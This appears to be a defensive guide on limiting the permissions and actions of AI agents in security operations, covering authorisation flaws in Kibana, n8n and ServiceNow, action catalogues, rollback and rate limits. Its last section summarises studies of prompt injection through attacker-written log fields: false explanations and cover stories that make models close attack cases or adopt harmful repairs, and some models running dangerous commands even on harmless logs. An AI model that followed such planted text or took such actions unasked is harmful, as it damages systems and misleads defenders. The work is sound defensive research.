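1. To reduce friction, a company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent.
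2. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's outputs and trust its actions.
3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow.
4. The attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments.
5. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays detection.

The payment system may well check at step 4 whether the purchasing agent is allowed to approve payments, which it is. But the system cannot check whether the person behind the request is allowed to approve them, because the request includes only the agent's identity. The attacker therefore does not need a stolen password or a flaw in the payment system.

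The patching agent that deleted firewall logs for an insider outside the privileged IT group was also a confused deputy. The company could have prevented the deletion either by limiting the agent's write access to the places where patches go or by requiring both the agent and the person asking to be authorized to perform an action. The second restriction is more general because it also covers harmful actions that nobody thought to remove from the agent's permissions.

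A SOC workflow often cannot use the double check, because an alert starts the run and there is no user whose rights it could compare. In a sense the attacker starts the run, since the attacker's activity raises the alert, and the attacker may also have written some of the text that the agents read. A SOC agent therefore depends more on its own narrow permissions than an employee chatbot does.

### CVE-2026-72665: from writing rules to isolating machines

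Narrow permissions only help if the product enforces them. In August 2026, the software company Elastic disclosed a flaw in Kibana, the interface analysts use for its security tools. Kibana has separate privileges for writing detection rules and for taking response actions on machines. NVD's *CVE-2026-72665 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how a user who could write and evaluate detection rules could also trigger response actions without the privileges for them. Depending on the action, this could disclose information from the machines or change their state.

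The cause was a missing authorisation check. A related flaw, which Elastic fixed in the same versions, shows how the two kinds of authority connect. According to Elastic's *Kibana 8.19.20, and 9.4.5 Security Update (ESA-2026-95)* (2026), someone with only rule-writing privileges could attach automatic actions, such as isolating a machine, to a rule. When the rule raised an alert, Kibana carried out those actions on the matching machines.

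Elastic's *Kibana 8.19.20, and 9.4.5 Security Update (ESA-2026-96)* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-72665, rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10. The flaw affects versions 8.5.0 to 8.19.19 and 9.0.0 to 9.4.4 in deployments that use Elastic's EDR component or its tool for querying machines. Customers who run Kibana themselves have to upgrade, because Elastic offers no workaround. Elastic had already fixed its serverless cloud service before the disclosure.

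There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. In the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-72665* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment on 14 August, a day after the record appeared, so it covers very little time. Elastic found the flaw itself and has identified no specific indicators of compromise, so customers have no published trace to look for in their logs, and past misuse could be hard to spot.

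Elastic had fixed a similar flaw five months earlier, on 19 March, according to Cybersecurity Help's *#VU124150 Missing authorization in Kibana* (2026). People who managed detection rules could configure machine isolation without the right to isolate machines. Elastic's *Kibana 8.19.12, 9.2.6, 9.3.1 Security Update (ESA-2026-19)* (2026) explains that Kibana checked users' rights when they updated a rule that already had response actions, but not when they added the first action to an existing rule.

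In March, Elastic advised companies to let only people with response rights manage rules as an interim measure. A company that does this either has fewer people writing rules or gives more people the power to isolate machines. The restriction would presumably have reduced the exposure in August too.

None of these flaws involves a language model, but they matter for agents because writing detection rules looks like a safe job to give them, and Roblox already has agents that do it. On an affected version of Kibana, an agent permitted only to write rules could have isolated machines, and a reviewer would not have known this from reading its list of permissions.

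### Flaws in agent-building platforms

The low-code platforms also store credentials and control who may use them. In n8n, colleagues can share a workflow without sharing every credential they own. NVD's *CVE-2026-54307 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw, published in June, that let a person with editing rights on a shared workflow use other people's credentials. n8n had enforced its ownership checks only partially, and it fixed the flaw in versions 1.123.55, 2.25.7 and 2.26.2.

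A month later, GitLab's *GHSA-cj9h-qx8g-pq2g* (2026) reported that these checks also missed some places where a workflow can refer to a credential. In May, OSV's *GHSA-6h4j-wcr9-2vg7* (2026) had listed a flaw in which n8n required only permission to read a credential when it should have required permission to change it. After three such flaws in ten weeks, a SOC would be prudent to assume that anyone who can edit a workflow might reach other credentials in the same installation. It could run the workflows used to contain compromised machines and accounts in a separate installation with very few editors.

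ServiceNow had a more serious problem, because the attacker did not need an account. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an outsider who knew an employee's email address could act as that employee. He told TechInformed that ServiceNow used the same secret for chat integrations in every customer's installation. According to AppOmni, the platform then accepted an email address as proof of the user's identity. The outsider could direct AI agents with the employee's rights, and Costello demonstrated this by creating a new administrator account.

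ServiceNow updated most of the installations it hosts on 30 October 2025 and sent patches to customers who host their own. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January, when ServiceNow published its advisory, that there was no evidence of exploitation. The GCVE record classes the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges, although Costello's account begins with a failure to verify identity. Both problems matter because an impersonator can do more damage when the agents have more power. Costello also warned that investigators cannot tell from the conversation logs whether somebody impersonated the user. They would need other evidence, such as an administrator's request coming from an unfamiliar network address.

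In Copilot Studio, a builder can create a similar exposure without any flaw in the product. Microsoft gives the example of a support worker who connects a help desk agent to an internal database through MCP. He turns off authentication because he assumes only employees will use the agent. Anyone with the link can now query the database, and the security team gets no alert that the agent exists. Microsoft says this agent has more than half of the ten misconfigurations on its list. Administrators can block unauthenticated agents by policy. Microsoft also advises builders to keep passwords and keys in a vault instead of writing them into the workflow, because anyone who can view the workflow may copy them.

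### A procedure for granting access

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners contains most of what a builder needs to prevent these problems, but its recommendations are spread across several lists. A builder could apply them in this order.

**Each agent should have its own identity.** The SOC can then withdraw one agent's access without stopping the others, and can tell from the logs which agent acted. The agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and refusing access to any agent not on it. Each entry should name the agent's owner, because Microsoft also finds agents still running after their owners have left the company.

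Agents with separate identities can still share credentials. In Microsoft's system for agent identities, each agent has its own permissions, but the credentials belong to a shared template called a blueprint. Compass Security (2026) points out that an attacker who compromises a blueprint's credentials may affect every agent under it. It would make sense to give an agent that can disable accounts its own blueprint.

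The agencies suggest dividing agents into three roles. A reader retrieves data, an actuator changes systems, and an orchestrator determines which of them runs next. Lazer and colleagues cite a related argument for giving each security agent one narrow function, which limits the actions it can take. A reader agent misled by planted text has no credential to isolate anything, but it can still pass a false finding to the actuator. Separating the roles therefore reduces the confused deputy problem without removing it.

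**Credentials should expire.** A thief can use a permanent key until someone notices the theft. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete and, for high-impact actions, credentials issued only when needed.

**Systems should check an agent's permissions at every call.** In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that handles support tickets relies on permissions it received at start-up. An attacker who has compromised one of its components can keep using sensitive account functions because nothing checks the later requests. The finance workflow could have the same problem if it waits two hours for an approval. If the SOC withdraws the response agent's access during that wait, the command will still run unless the system checks permissions again.

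**Agents should not be able to change their own rights, directly or indirectly.** In Azure, for example, an agent with the Owner role can assign roles, including to itself. An agent that can edit its own workflow could connect itself to a more powerful credential. The right to write rules may also give an agent more power than its name suggests, as the Kibana flaws show. According to its documentation, Microsoft blocks one of these routes by preventing the user accounts it creates for agents from holding privileged administrator roles.

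The platform should record each call in a store that no agent can write to. If the patching agent had then tried to delete the firewall logs, the attempt would have failed and left a record. When a person made the request, the record should name both the person and the agent.

### Permissions for the finance workflow

In the finance workflow, the diagram determines which agent runs next, so the workflow itself is the orchestrator. The durations below are only examples.

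| Identity | Role | Can read | Can change | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Orchestrator | The alert and the agents' output fields | The case file | Valid for one run |
| Triage agent | Reader | Alerts, recent sign-ins, staff directory | Nothing | Valid for one run |
| Investigation agent | Reader | Full sign-in history, EDR records | Nothing | Valid for one run |
| Response agent | Actuator | The case file | Isolation of staff laptops, status of ordinary staff accounts | Issued for one command, valid for ten minutes |

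None of the four can assign roles, edit the workflow, write detection rules or alter the logs. The agents also cannot write to the case file. The workflow copies their output into it, so the triage agent does not need write permission just to add a comment.

L. Hansen releases the payroll, so the SOC leaves her account out of the group of ordinary staff accounts. The response agent can isolate her laptop, but if it tries to disable her account, the identity system blocks the attempt and an analyst has to decide. The table does not stop the agent from isolating a colleague's laptop by mistake, because it lets the agent isolate any staff laptop. Preventing that mistake requires limits on the individual command.

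In Sentinel, the Reader role is enough for the triage agent. Microsoft's table of recommended roles lists the Contributor role for programs that perform automated management tasks, but that role also lets them edit detection rules. A builder who copied that recommendation would let the triage agent switch off the rule that raised the alert.

### The cost of tight permissions

The table requires four identities, though a single shared account would be quicker to set up. Missing permissions can also be hard to diagnose. In *(Solution) Microsoft Sentinel*, Nemnom describes a playbook that would not run, even after more than two days of collecting logs with Microsoft's Sentinel team to find the cause. As a workaround, the team suggested giving Sentinel's service account a role over the whole resource group, which would let any automation rule run any playbook in the group.

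Tightening permissions on a live system can break it. When an administrator blocks the use of authors' credentials in Copilot Studio, the change applies immediately to every tool of every agent in that environment. Chatbot users only see a request to sign in, but a workflow that starts from an alert stops working. If this happens at night, an infected laptop may stay on the network until morning. A SOC should therefore try the change in a test environment first and set up failed calls to notify the analyst on duty.

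People under pressure to get a workflow running often widen its access. Duffy (2026), a builder writing on a Microsoft forum, wanted his agent to give colleagues ServiceNow data that they could not access themselves. He changed a setting so that the agent used his own credentials. His access was read-only, which limited the possible harm, but the same setting also works for an account that can disable users.

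Refusing every such request has its own risk. Eric Woodruff, chief identity architect at the security company Semperis, told TechInformed that overly strict rules can drive staff to AI tools the company does not manage. A SOC could instead grant the extra access with an owner and an expiry date a few days away, and use the log of refused calls to find which single permission the agent was missing.

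## Limiting actions and making them reversible

Even with narrow permissions, the finance workflow needs rules for each command that specify which machine it may target, how often it may run and how someone can reverse it.

### From open-ended commands to a catalogue

A shell, which runs whatever command the model writes, is the most flexible tool a builder can give an agent. An agent with a shell can block an internet address, but it can also delete a folder because of a misplaced space. No reviewer can list in advance everything it might run.

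A catalogue replaces the shell with a short list of permitted actions. The model picks an action and supplies its arguments, such as the name of a laptop. Ordinary code, with no AI in it, checks the arguments. If they pass, the code puts them into a command template that somebody wrote and tested beforehand, and runs the result. An entry for the finance workflow might look like this:

```
action:    isolate_laptop
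argument:  laptop_id
checks:    laptop_id appears in the original alert
           laptop_id belongs to the staff laptop group
           laptop_id is not on the protected list
           fewer than 5 isolations in the last 60 minutes
run:       EDR isolate command
expires:   after 60 minutes, with a warning to the analyst at 45
undo:      EDR release command
```

The model has no way to issue its own commands. The first check also stops the agent from isolating a colleague's laptop by mistake. However, if the agent finds two more infected laptops, it cannot isolate them, so the workflow should send those to an analyst.

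*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT services, likewise advises against broad shell access as the default. It also points out that even a perfect check enforces only the rules its author modelled, and cannot correct for stale evidence or a command that fails to take effect. If the inventory assigns FIN-LT-27 to the wrong employee, the command can pass every check and still isolate the wrong person's machine.

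### A constrained-action pipeline and its tests

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built a catalogue of this kind. XDR stands for extended detection and response, which combines endpoint telemetry with other sources. In their system, small programs on each machine send events to a central manager, which groups them into incidents. A language model reads the incident with a redacted excerpt of the log, and returns an analysis and a list of proposed actions. It has six to choose from:

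- block an IP address
- kill a process
- quarantine a file
- delete a file
- disable a user
- run a custom script from the manager's templates

The manager makes three checks before sending a command. The action must be on the list. Each argument must fit a pattern, so a request to block an address must contain a valid address. The finished command must use only approved programs and contain no characters that have a special meaning to the shell. The manager also limits how many actions run in each cycle and imposes a waiting time before the same rule can act on the same target again.

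Some entries allow more than they need to. "Custom script" covers anything an administrator has added to the templates. "Delete file" is hard to justify because "quarantine file" usually achieves the same result and a team can reverse it.

The researchers simulated three attacks, which produced 54 alerts and 41 proposed actions. For a password-guessing attack, the model proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times, correctly each time. For a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a machine, it proposed killing a process but took the target from the wrong field of the alert. When the attacker misused a valid account, the model proposed blocking the attacker's address four times but never proposed disabling the account, apparently because the address was prominent in the log.

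Koutidis and colleagues count both kinds of error as contained, which seems generous. The argument check would have rejected the kill command because its target had the wrong format, but it would have accepted the number of some other running process. The catalogue would have let the four blocks through because they were permitted and well formed, and the attacker could have signed in to the account from another address. The system ran in manual mode, so all 41 actions waited for approval and none ran. The test therefore did not measure harm to live machines.

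A second layer screens the model's input for prompt injection, which is text in the data that the model treats as an instruction. Without this layer, the model recognised 50 of 200 hostile log entries (25.0%). With it, the system caught 189 (94.5%) and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines. The catalogue limits what the 11 missed entries could make the model do. The median time per call rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because a message that passes needs three model calls instead of one. Putting a smaller model in front reduced the median to 0.18 seconds, but the share of hostile entries caught fell to 58.0%. The hostile texts came from public collections of jailbreak prompts, which may be easier to spot than a sentence that suggests blocking a certain address.

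Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a catalogue of actions helps on its own in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, though in a cloud application rather than a SOC. They injected five kinds of fault into a test version of a social network, 100 times each. When the model's repairs ran directly, they degraded 25.6% of previously healthy services. When the model had to choose from five typed actions, such as restarting a service or rolling back its configuration, the figure fell to 14.2%. More than half of the damage remained because a valid restart can still disrupt every service that depends on the restarted one.

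### Which actions a team can undo

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The table roughly classifies eight common responses this way. The times are estimates, counted from when somebody notices the mistake.

| Action | Reversible? | Time to undo | Blast radius | Evidence destroyed |
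|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a domain | Yes | Minutes | Everyone who uses the domain | None, though the attacker may move to an unknown domain |
| End a session | No, but the user can sign in again | Minutes | One user and any unsaved work | Details of the live session |
| Reset a password | Only by issuing a new one | Minutes to hours | One user, and programs that use the password | None |
| Disable an account | Yes | Minutes | One user, or every job that runs under the account | None |
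| Isolate a laptop | Usually | Minutes, or a day if the release fails | One user | None on the machine, but the attacker's later traffic never occurs |
| Isolate a server | Usually | Minutes to hours, as services restart | Everyone who relies on the server | As for a laptop |
| Delete a file | Only from a copy | Minutes with a copy | One machine or a shared folder | The file itself |
| Wipe a machine | No | Hours to days to rebuild | One user or a whole service | Everything on the machine |

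A catalogue could block the last two actions until the workflow has saved the evidence. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, from the documentation for its EDR product Defender for Endpoint, describes a package that records a machine's running processes, network connections and scheduled tasks. Collection can fail if the machine's battery is low or its connection is metered, so the workflow has to confirm that the package arrived.

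The effects of isolation depend on the machine. An analyst can normally release a machine with one click, but Microsoft warns that machines behind web proxies may not recover. Isolating a server that runs Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for hosting virtual machines, cuts off every virtual machine on it. Laptops and servers therefore need separate entries in the catalogue. If a laptop is switched off when the command is sent, Defender keeps trying for up to three days, so a mistaken isolation could take effect after the analyst has closed the case.

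### Permanent loss from a reversible action

Suppose the response agent isolates Hansen's laptop at 16:40, and an analyst notices and releases it at 17:20. The laptop is unchanged, but the 17:00 payroll deadline has passed and the company pays its employees late. In a hospital, if the server that holds test results is unavailable for half an hour, a doctor may choose a treatment without them, and restoring the server does not reverse that choice. Koutidis and colleagues raise the same concern about industrial systems, where a wrong action could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller.

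An action is reversible in practice only if

time to notice + time to undo < time until the harm becomes permanent.

For Hansen's laptop at 16:40, the right-hand side is 20 minutes, but on most other days of the month it might be a day or more. A fixed label of "reversible" in the catalogue doesn't reflect this difference, so the company could add her laptop to the protected list on payroll days.

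Software that can undo its own changes may still be unable to undo their effects on other systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, distinguishes restoring an agent's stored data from undoing an effect outside the agent, such as a payment. It calls rollback the rarest capability in these systems and finds rollback of outside effects rarer still. *Parallax* (2026) proposes an agent design that saves the state of a system before any destructive action. Restoring that state cannot recall a sent email, so the design calls for human approval of irreversible actions on external systems.

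### Protected assets and expiry times

A protected-asset list names the targets that automation may not act on. In Wazuh, an open-source security platform, administrators can list addresses that automatic responses must never block, according to Wazuh's *Additional information*. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes similar exclusions for user accounts, device groups and address ranges.

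Microsoft recommends against excluding devices from automated response, because exclusions weaken the protection. An intruder who reaches an excluded server can continue the attack until a person intervenes. Excluding a group of devices also affects automated investigation of those devices, which a builder may not expect. One compromise is to contain critical servers only partially. On domain controllers, for example, which manage sign-ins across a network, Microsoft can block specific ports and directions of traffic while the server keeps running. Where this is not possible, a request to act on a protected asset should at least alert an analyst immediately.

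Expiry times limit how long a mistake lasts. According to Wazuh's *Types of active response*, the software reverses stateful responses, such as blocking an address, after a set time, but does not reverse stateless ones, such as deleting a file. Blocks can also get longer for repeat offenders, for example 10, 20 and then 30 minutes. The builder enters these longer times in minutes but the ordinary timeout in seconds, so it is easy to accidentally set a block that ends almost at once.

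If the attack is real and nobody has examined the laptop after an hour, letting the isolation expire reconnects the attacker. The sample catalogue entry therefore includes a warning to an analyst 15 minutes before the isolation ends, so that she can extend it. This works only if somebody is on duty, so a team with no night shift may prefer to set the expiry time for the morning. Microsoft limits its own automatic isolation to workstations and releases them automatically.

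### A worked example of a rate limit

Suppose the response agent starts isolating one healthy laptop per minute, and nobody notices for two hours. Without a limit, it isolates 120. If the catalogue allows only five isolations in any 60 minutes, it isolates ten. Five are in minutes 1 to 5 and five are in minutes 61 to 65, and the code rejects the 55 requests in between.

The cap also reduces the total time that laptops spend offline. Without it, the first laptop is offline for 119 minutes by the time somebody notices, the next for 118, and so on:

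119 + 118 + … + 1 + 0 = 7,140 minutes, or 119 hours.

With the cap, the total is

(119 + 118 + 117 + 116 + 115) + (59 + 58 + 57 + 56 + 55) = 870 minutes, or 14.5 hours.

| | No cap | Five per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops isolated after one hour | 60 | 5 |
| Laptops isolated after two hours | 120 | 10 |
| Total time offline by then | 119 hours | 14.5 hours |
| Time to release them all, at three minutes each | 6 hours | 30 minutes |
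| Still offline after two hours if isolation expires after one | 60 | 5 |

The effect of an hourly limit depends on how the code counts an hour. If the counter resets on the hour and the fault begins at 13:55, the agent can isolate five laptops before 14:00, five just after 14:00 and five more after 15:00, a total of 15 within the same two hours. Koutidis and colleagues' waiting time would not help, because it applies to repeated actions on one target and every laptop is a new target. Their limit on actions per cycle would help, but they do not give its value.

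A refused request is also a useful alarm. The sixth request arrives in minute 6 and is refused. If the refusal sends a message to an analyst who responds within ten minutes, the fault affects only five laptops.

The same cap would do harm during a real mass attack. If ransomware has reached 60 laptops, an agent limited to five per hour isolates the last of them about 11 hours after the first. Attackers can act much faster. Microsoft reports that its software isolated a computer at the direct-selling company QNET 128 seconds after the first alert, before the attacker's next program could establish itself. A cap of five would not have delayed this isolation, since only one machine was involved, but in a larger attack a sixth machine could have waited most of an hour. An attacker who knows about the cap might also set off five false alarms to use it up before the real attack.

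An analyst should be able to raise the cap on an agent's actions for a particular incident. Some products also have their own limits. Microsoft Defender can make other machines block traffic from a suspect device, but Microsoft recommends doing this for at most 100 devices at a time to avoid performance problems.

### Dry runs and simulation

In a dry run, the workflow does everything except send the command. The log contains the exact command and its target, so an analyst can see, for example, that the agent would have isolated the payroll server. She still has to figure out what would have stopped working as a result. A simulation estimates this by applying the action to a model of the network.

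Cai and colleagues added a simulation to their catalogue. It copies the connections between services, replays the last five minutes of telemetry and applies the proposed action for 60 simulated seconds. It then estimates the blast radius B of an action a:

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

The sum covers the services within three connections of the target. Here w(s) is a service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the fraction of the simulated time for which the action degrades that service. The system combines B with a score r for how easily a team can reverse this type of action, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for a configuration rollback:

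confidence = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions being considered in the same incident. An action runs automatically if its confidence is at least 0.6. A restart with half the maximum blast radius has a confidence of 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so it goes to a person.

The confidence can never fall below r, because B can never exceed B_max. A configuration rollback therefore always scores at least 0.90 and always runs, even if the simulation predicts that it will degrade every service. If a SOC copied this formula and gave account disabling a high r, the agent would disable accounts on payroll day however much disruption the simulation predicted.

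Damage to healthy services fell from 14.2% with the catalogue alone to 5.2%, and the simulation added about eight seconds per action. However, the system sent 35% of its actions to people, so part of the improvement may come from automating less. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12% to below 2% but increased the share of actions sent to people from 5% to 80%. An action that looks harmless in the simulation but targets the wrong service can still run.

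Two designs would bring simulation into the security operations center. In *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026), a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) chooses the steps of an investigation, and a language model explains the result. In *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026), a language model proposes explanations for an alert, checks them against a map of the network and ranks the possible responses. Both teams used sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

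| | Tested | Described without test results |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-RL | Loading 24 million sign-in links (14.2 minutes); raising an alert (2.31 seconds on average); identifying simulated attackers (precision 0.91, recall 0.87); producing a recommendation (median 6.33 seconds) | Simulating containment on a copy of the network; rollback scripts; automatic containment for reversible actions; a switch that returns the system to rule-based monitoring |
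| AgentSOC | One worked case, drawn from 5,000 events on an invented network of 50 nodes; a ranked recommendation in about 506 milliseconds; responses in dry-run mode | Acting on live systems; rollback; checking whether an action worked and learning from the outcome |

Sentinel-RL's precision of 0.91 means that 91% of the cases it labelled as attacks were attacks, and its recall of 0.87 means that it found 87% of the attacks. These figures measure detection, not containment, because the trained policy can only query four sources or deliver a verdict. Vallabhaneni and colleagues do not make clear when a person must approve an action. They write in one place that every change to the infrastructure needs a person's approval, and in another that reversible containment runs automatically after a second AI agent has checked it. They class disconnecting a machine as irreversible, which is stricter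 than most products.

AgentSOC ranks responses by 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact. The score does not include reversibility. In the worked example, isolating a finance workstation scored 0.7 × 0.92 − 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.599, disabling the user scored 0.498 and monitoring scored 0.105. Even with the maximum business impact of 1, isolation would score 0.344, so with these weights it would rank above monitoring in this example however disruptive it was. A separate check is supposed to send high-impact responses to an analyst, but Roy and Singh do not report testing it on one.

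The worked case also shows how a simulation can mislead. AgentSOC rejected the innocent explanation, a misconfiguration, because its map contained no service or task linked to the user. On a real network, a missing entry may only mean that nobody updated the map.

### Preparing the rollback

Before an agent acts, the workflow should record the state the action will change so that a rollback can restore it. If the agent disables an account that the personnel department had already disabled, a rollback that simply re-enables the account would give a former employee access again.

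The undo command should be a fixed template, like the action itself. Vallabhaneni and colleagues propose an agent that generates a rollback script for every action, which an analyst could run with one click. Generating the script brings back the open-ended commands that a catalogue removes. The analyst is also in a hurry at that point and unlikely to read the script closely.

Somebody must also have the access to run the rollback. The response agent's credential in the finance workflow expires after ten minutes, so the rollback needs its own identity, which could release laptops but not isolate them. Releases should not count towards the cap on isolations. At least one analyst account should be one that the agent cannot change, in case the agent disables the accounts of the people who would correct it.

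Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes a single console where analysts can release devices and re-enable accounts after an investigation. A team still needs to practise this on its own machines, including some behind a proxy. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, rollback succeeded 55% of the time when the model's repairs ran directly and 90% of the time with the simulation in place.

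## Handling evidence that attackers can write

A catalogue can check that an agent is isolating a permitted laptop, but not whether the isolation is justified. The agent bases that decision on telemetry, some of which attackers write.

### What attackers write in the logs

When somebody fails to sign in, the log records the user name they typed. A web server records the address a visitor requested, even if no such page exists, and the browser name sent with the request. The sender of an email chooses its subject and text, and whoever builds a malicious file chooses its name and contents. A SOC can't discard these fields, because they are often the best evidence of an attack.

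The records behind the alert about L. Hansen, the finance employee, mix fields that outsiders control with fields that they don't:

| Record | The attacker writes | The attacker can influence | The company's systems write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in to Hansen's account | Browser name | Network address | Time and result of the sign-in |
| Email with the invoice | Subject, text, file name | Sending server | Time of delivery |
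| Contact with the unknown domain | Domain name, full web address | Number and timing of requests | The laptop's identifier |

The last column is reliable only while the attacker does not control the machine that produces the record. An intruder with administrator rights on Hansen's laptop might be able to interfere with its EDR software.

*The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a research note from the University of Illinois, explains that such text can steer a language model because the model processes its instructions and outside content in the same stream of text, with no reliable separation between the two. An attacker usually has to plant the text in a web page or document that the victim later opens. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that attackers can skip this step in a SOC, because the company logs whatever they send. One web request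 can therefore contain both an attack and the text meant to hide it.

Planted text can mislead a model without looking like an instruction. *ALIBI* (2026) describes text inside a malicious program that presents the program as a legitimate security component and gives innocent explanations for functions common in malware. The model reaches the wrong verdict even though it follows its own instructions. *ALIBI* also cites a real sample from 2025, named Skynet by Check Point Research, in which a cruder text tried to override the instructions of AI analysers. The model recognised and refused that attempt. Most other evidence comes from experiments, which show what attackers could do but not how often they do it.

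### From a log field to a command

Suppose the attacker who signs in as Hansen puts a false explanation in the browser name. That explanation could do harm at three points in the finance workflow.

The triage agent might accept the explanation and return the verdict "harmless". The workflow then closes the case, and no other agent looks at it. If the triage agent passes the case on, the investigation agent might repeat the explanation as fact in its finding. An analyst who reads only the finding would then refuse to disable the account. The attacker might instead write text that blames a colleague's machine, and the response agent could then ask to isolate the wrong laptop.

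Handoffs between agents make this harder to catch. The response agent receives only a short finding from the investigation agent, not the browser name. The investigation agent has already rewritten the attacker's claim in its own words, so a filter that screens the response agent's input for hostile text won't find any.

### Labels, summaries and advice

Pandey and Bhujang published measurements of these effects in May 2026. They generated 200 log entries for each test, 120 of them malicious, and added planted text to one field of every malicious entry. They then had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, label the entries, summarise them or recommend a response, without giving it any tools.

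The planted texts were of four kinds: direct orders to ignore earlier instructions, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's own structure, and orders disguised as encoded data. Testing each kind on three tasks with four levels of defence gave 48 conditions. A planted text succeeded if the model called a malicious entry harmless, omitted or played down the attack in a summary, or advised against acting.

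| Task and most effective text | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked, with a keyword filter | Marked, with fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label: false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Summary: imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Advice: imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average over all tasks and texts | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

The averages understate the problem because they include direct orders, which rarely worked, and imitations of encoded data, which never did. An attacker would soon stop using both. For the other two kinds of text, the average success rate fell from about 51% without a defence to 24% with fixed answers.

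Fixed answers have the lowest average but are not the best defence for every task. They stop the model from writing its own misleading sentence, but it can still choose the wrong sentence from the list. Against false authority, they did worse than just marking the fields.

Summaries were the most vulnerable because a summary can mislead by leaving things out. In the condition where 96% of attacks succeeded, none of the summaries explicitly called the entry benign, so a program that searched them for that word would have missed every attack.

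The experiment used one small model and synthetic logs, so its percentages may not apply to other systems. A simulator that Pandey and Bhujang built from older published results predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in undefended labelling, but they never succeeded with the real model. A SOC that tests its agents only with direct orders could therefore wrongly conclude that they are safe.

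### Manipulated logs and harmful repairs

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, studied agents that diagnose and repair IT systems. Their attack needs no password and no knowledge of the agent:

1. The attacker sends a public website requests that will fail, for example for pages that do not exist. The requests contain a false explanation for the errors and a repair to match.
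2. The application logs the failed requests, including the planted text.
3. The errors set off an alert. In the experiments, this took more than 100 errors within 60 seconds.
4. The alert starts the agent, which reads the logs, finds the explanation and adopts the repair.

The repair leaves the system open to attack. It might install software from a source the attacker controls, downgrade a program to a version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting.

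In the USENIX Security 2026 version of their paper, Pasquini and colleagues report 180 trials, five for each combination of three sample applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. The agent settled on the attacker's repair in 90% of trials. Some agents would only recommend a repair to a person, so this figure does not measure how often systems were damaged. The more careful agent design with the newer model still failed 82% of the time.

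The attack depended on the false explanation. When the researchers replaced it with ten ordinary prompt injections, none worked, and in over half of those runs the agent identified the logs as malicious. Two commercial-grade detectors, from Microsoft and Meta, caught none of the false explanations, and a third detector caught 15%. The agents also tended to add true details to their diagnoses, such as the exact version of the web server. An engineer who saw a correct detail that the attacker had not supplied might trust the rest of the diagnosis.

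Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to work on SOCs, which process similar records in a similar way, but they did not test one.

### Tests on newer models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) gave eight models cloud logs containing planted commands, along with tools that recorded the commands the models tried to run but didn't execute them. When told to investigate and fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command in 86.2% of trials and GPT-4o in 52.5%. The rates were much lower for two models from 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 (8.8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0%).

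A model could resist the planted command and still act dangerously. Sonnet 4.6 noticed the planted text in 72% of trials, yet in 19% it ran some other command that Shah classed as dangerous. It ran none in 50 trials with harmless logs. Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs (18%) as on hostile ones (16%), so it could act dangerously even without an attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a command as suspicious, removed the obviously malicious part and ran the rest.

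Input filters helped very little. Microsoft's filter caught one of 32 texts planted in logs and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts outside a log. The surrounding timestamps and error codes apparently make the texts look routine.

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher success rate, averaging 83.4% across three production models. Attacks that split the planted text over several log entries, which defeats filters that check one entry at a time, still succeeded 76.4% of the time. Combining input filtering, stricter prompts and output checks cut the success rate to 8.4%.

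The most recent results are for Google's Gemini 4. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company modelled on Google's published infrastructure and had Gemini 4 triage its alerts. Fixed texts that gave the model orders never worked. Canale then used another AI model as the attacker, which wrote plausible cover stories, such as an authorised repair, checked whether the alert was closed, and tried again.

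With no planted text, Gemini 4 wrongly closed 4 of 28 attack cases. Planted cover stories made it close 17% of the other 24 on the first attempt, and further attempts did not raise that share. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller Google model, the share rose from 22% on the first attempt to 56% within eight attempts. Real attackers rarely see the verdict, but they can often infer it from whether the stolen account still works.

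Better models seem to resist planted orders almost completely but false explanations only partly. False explanations are harder to reject because real logs contain true ones that look just like them. For example, an administrator may really have run an odd command during an emergency repair.

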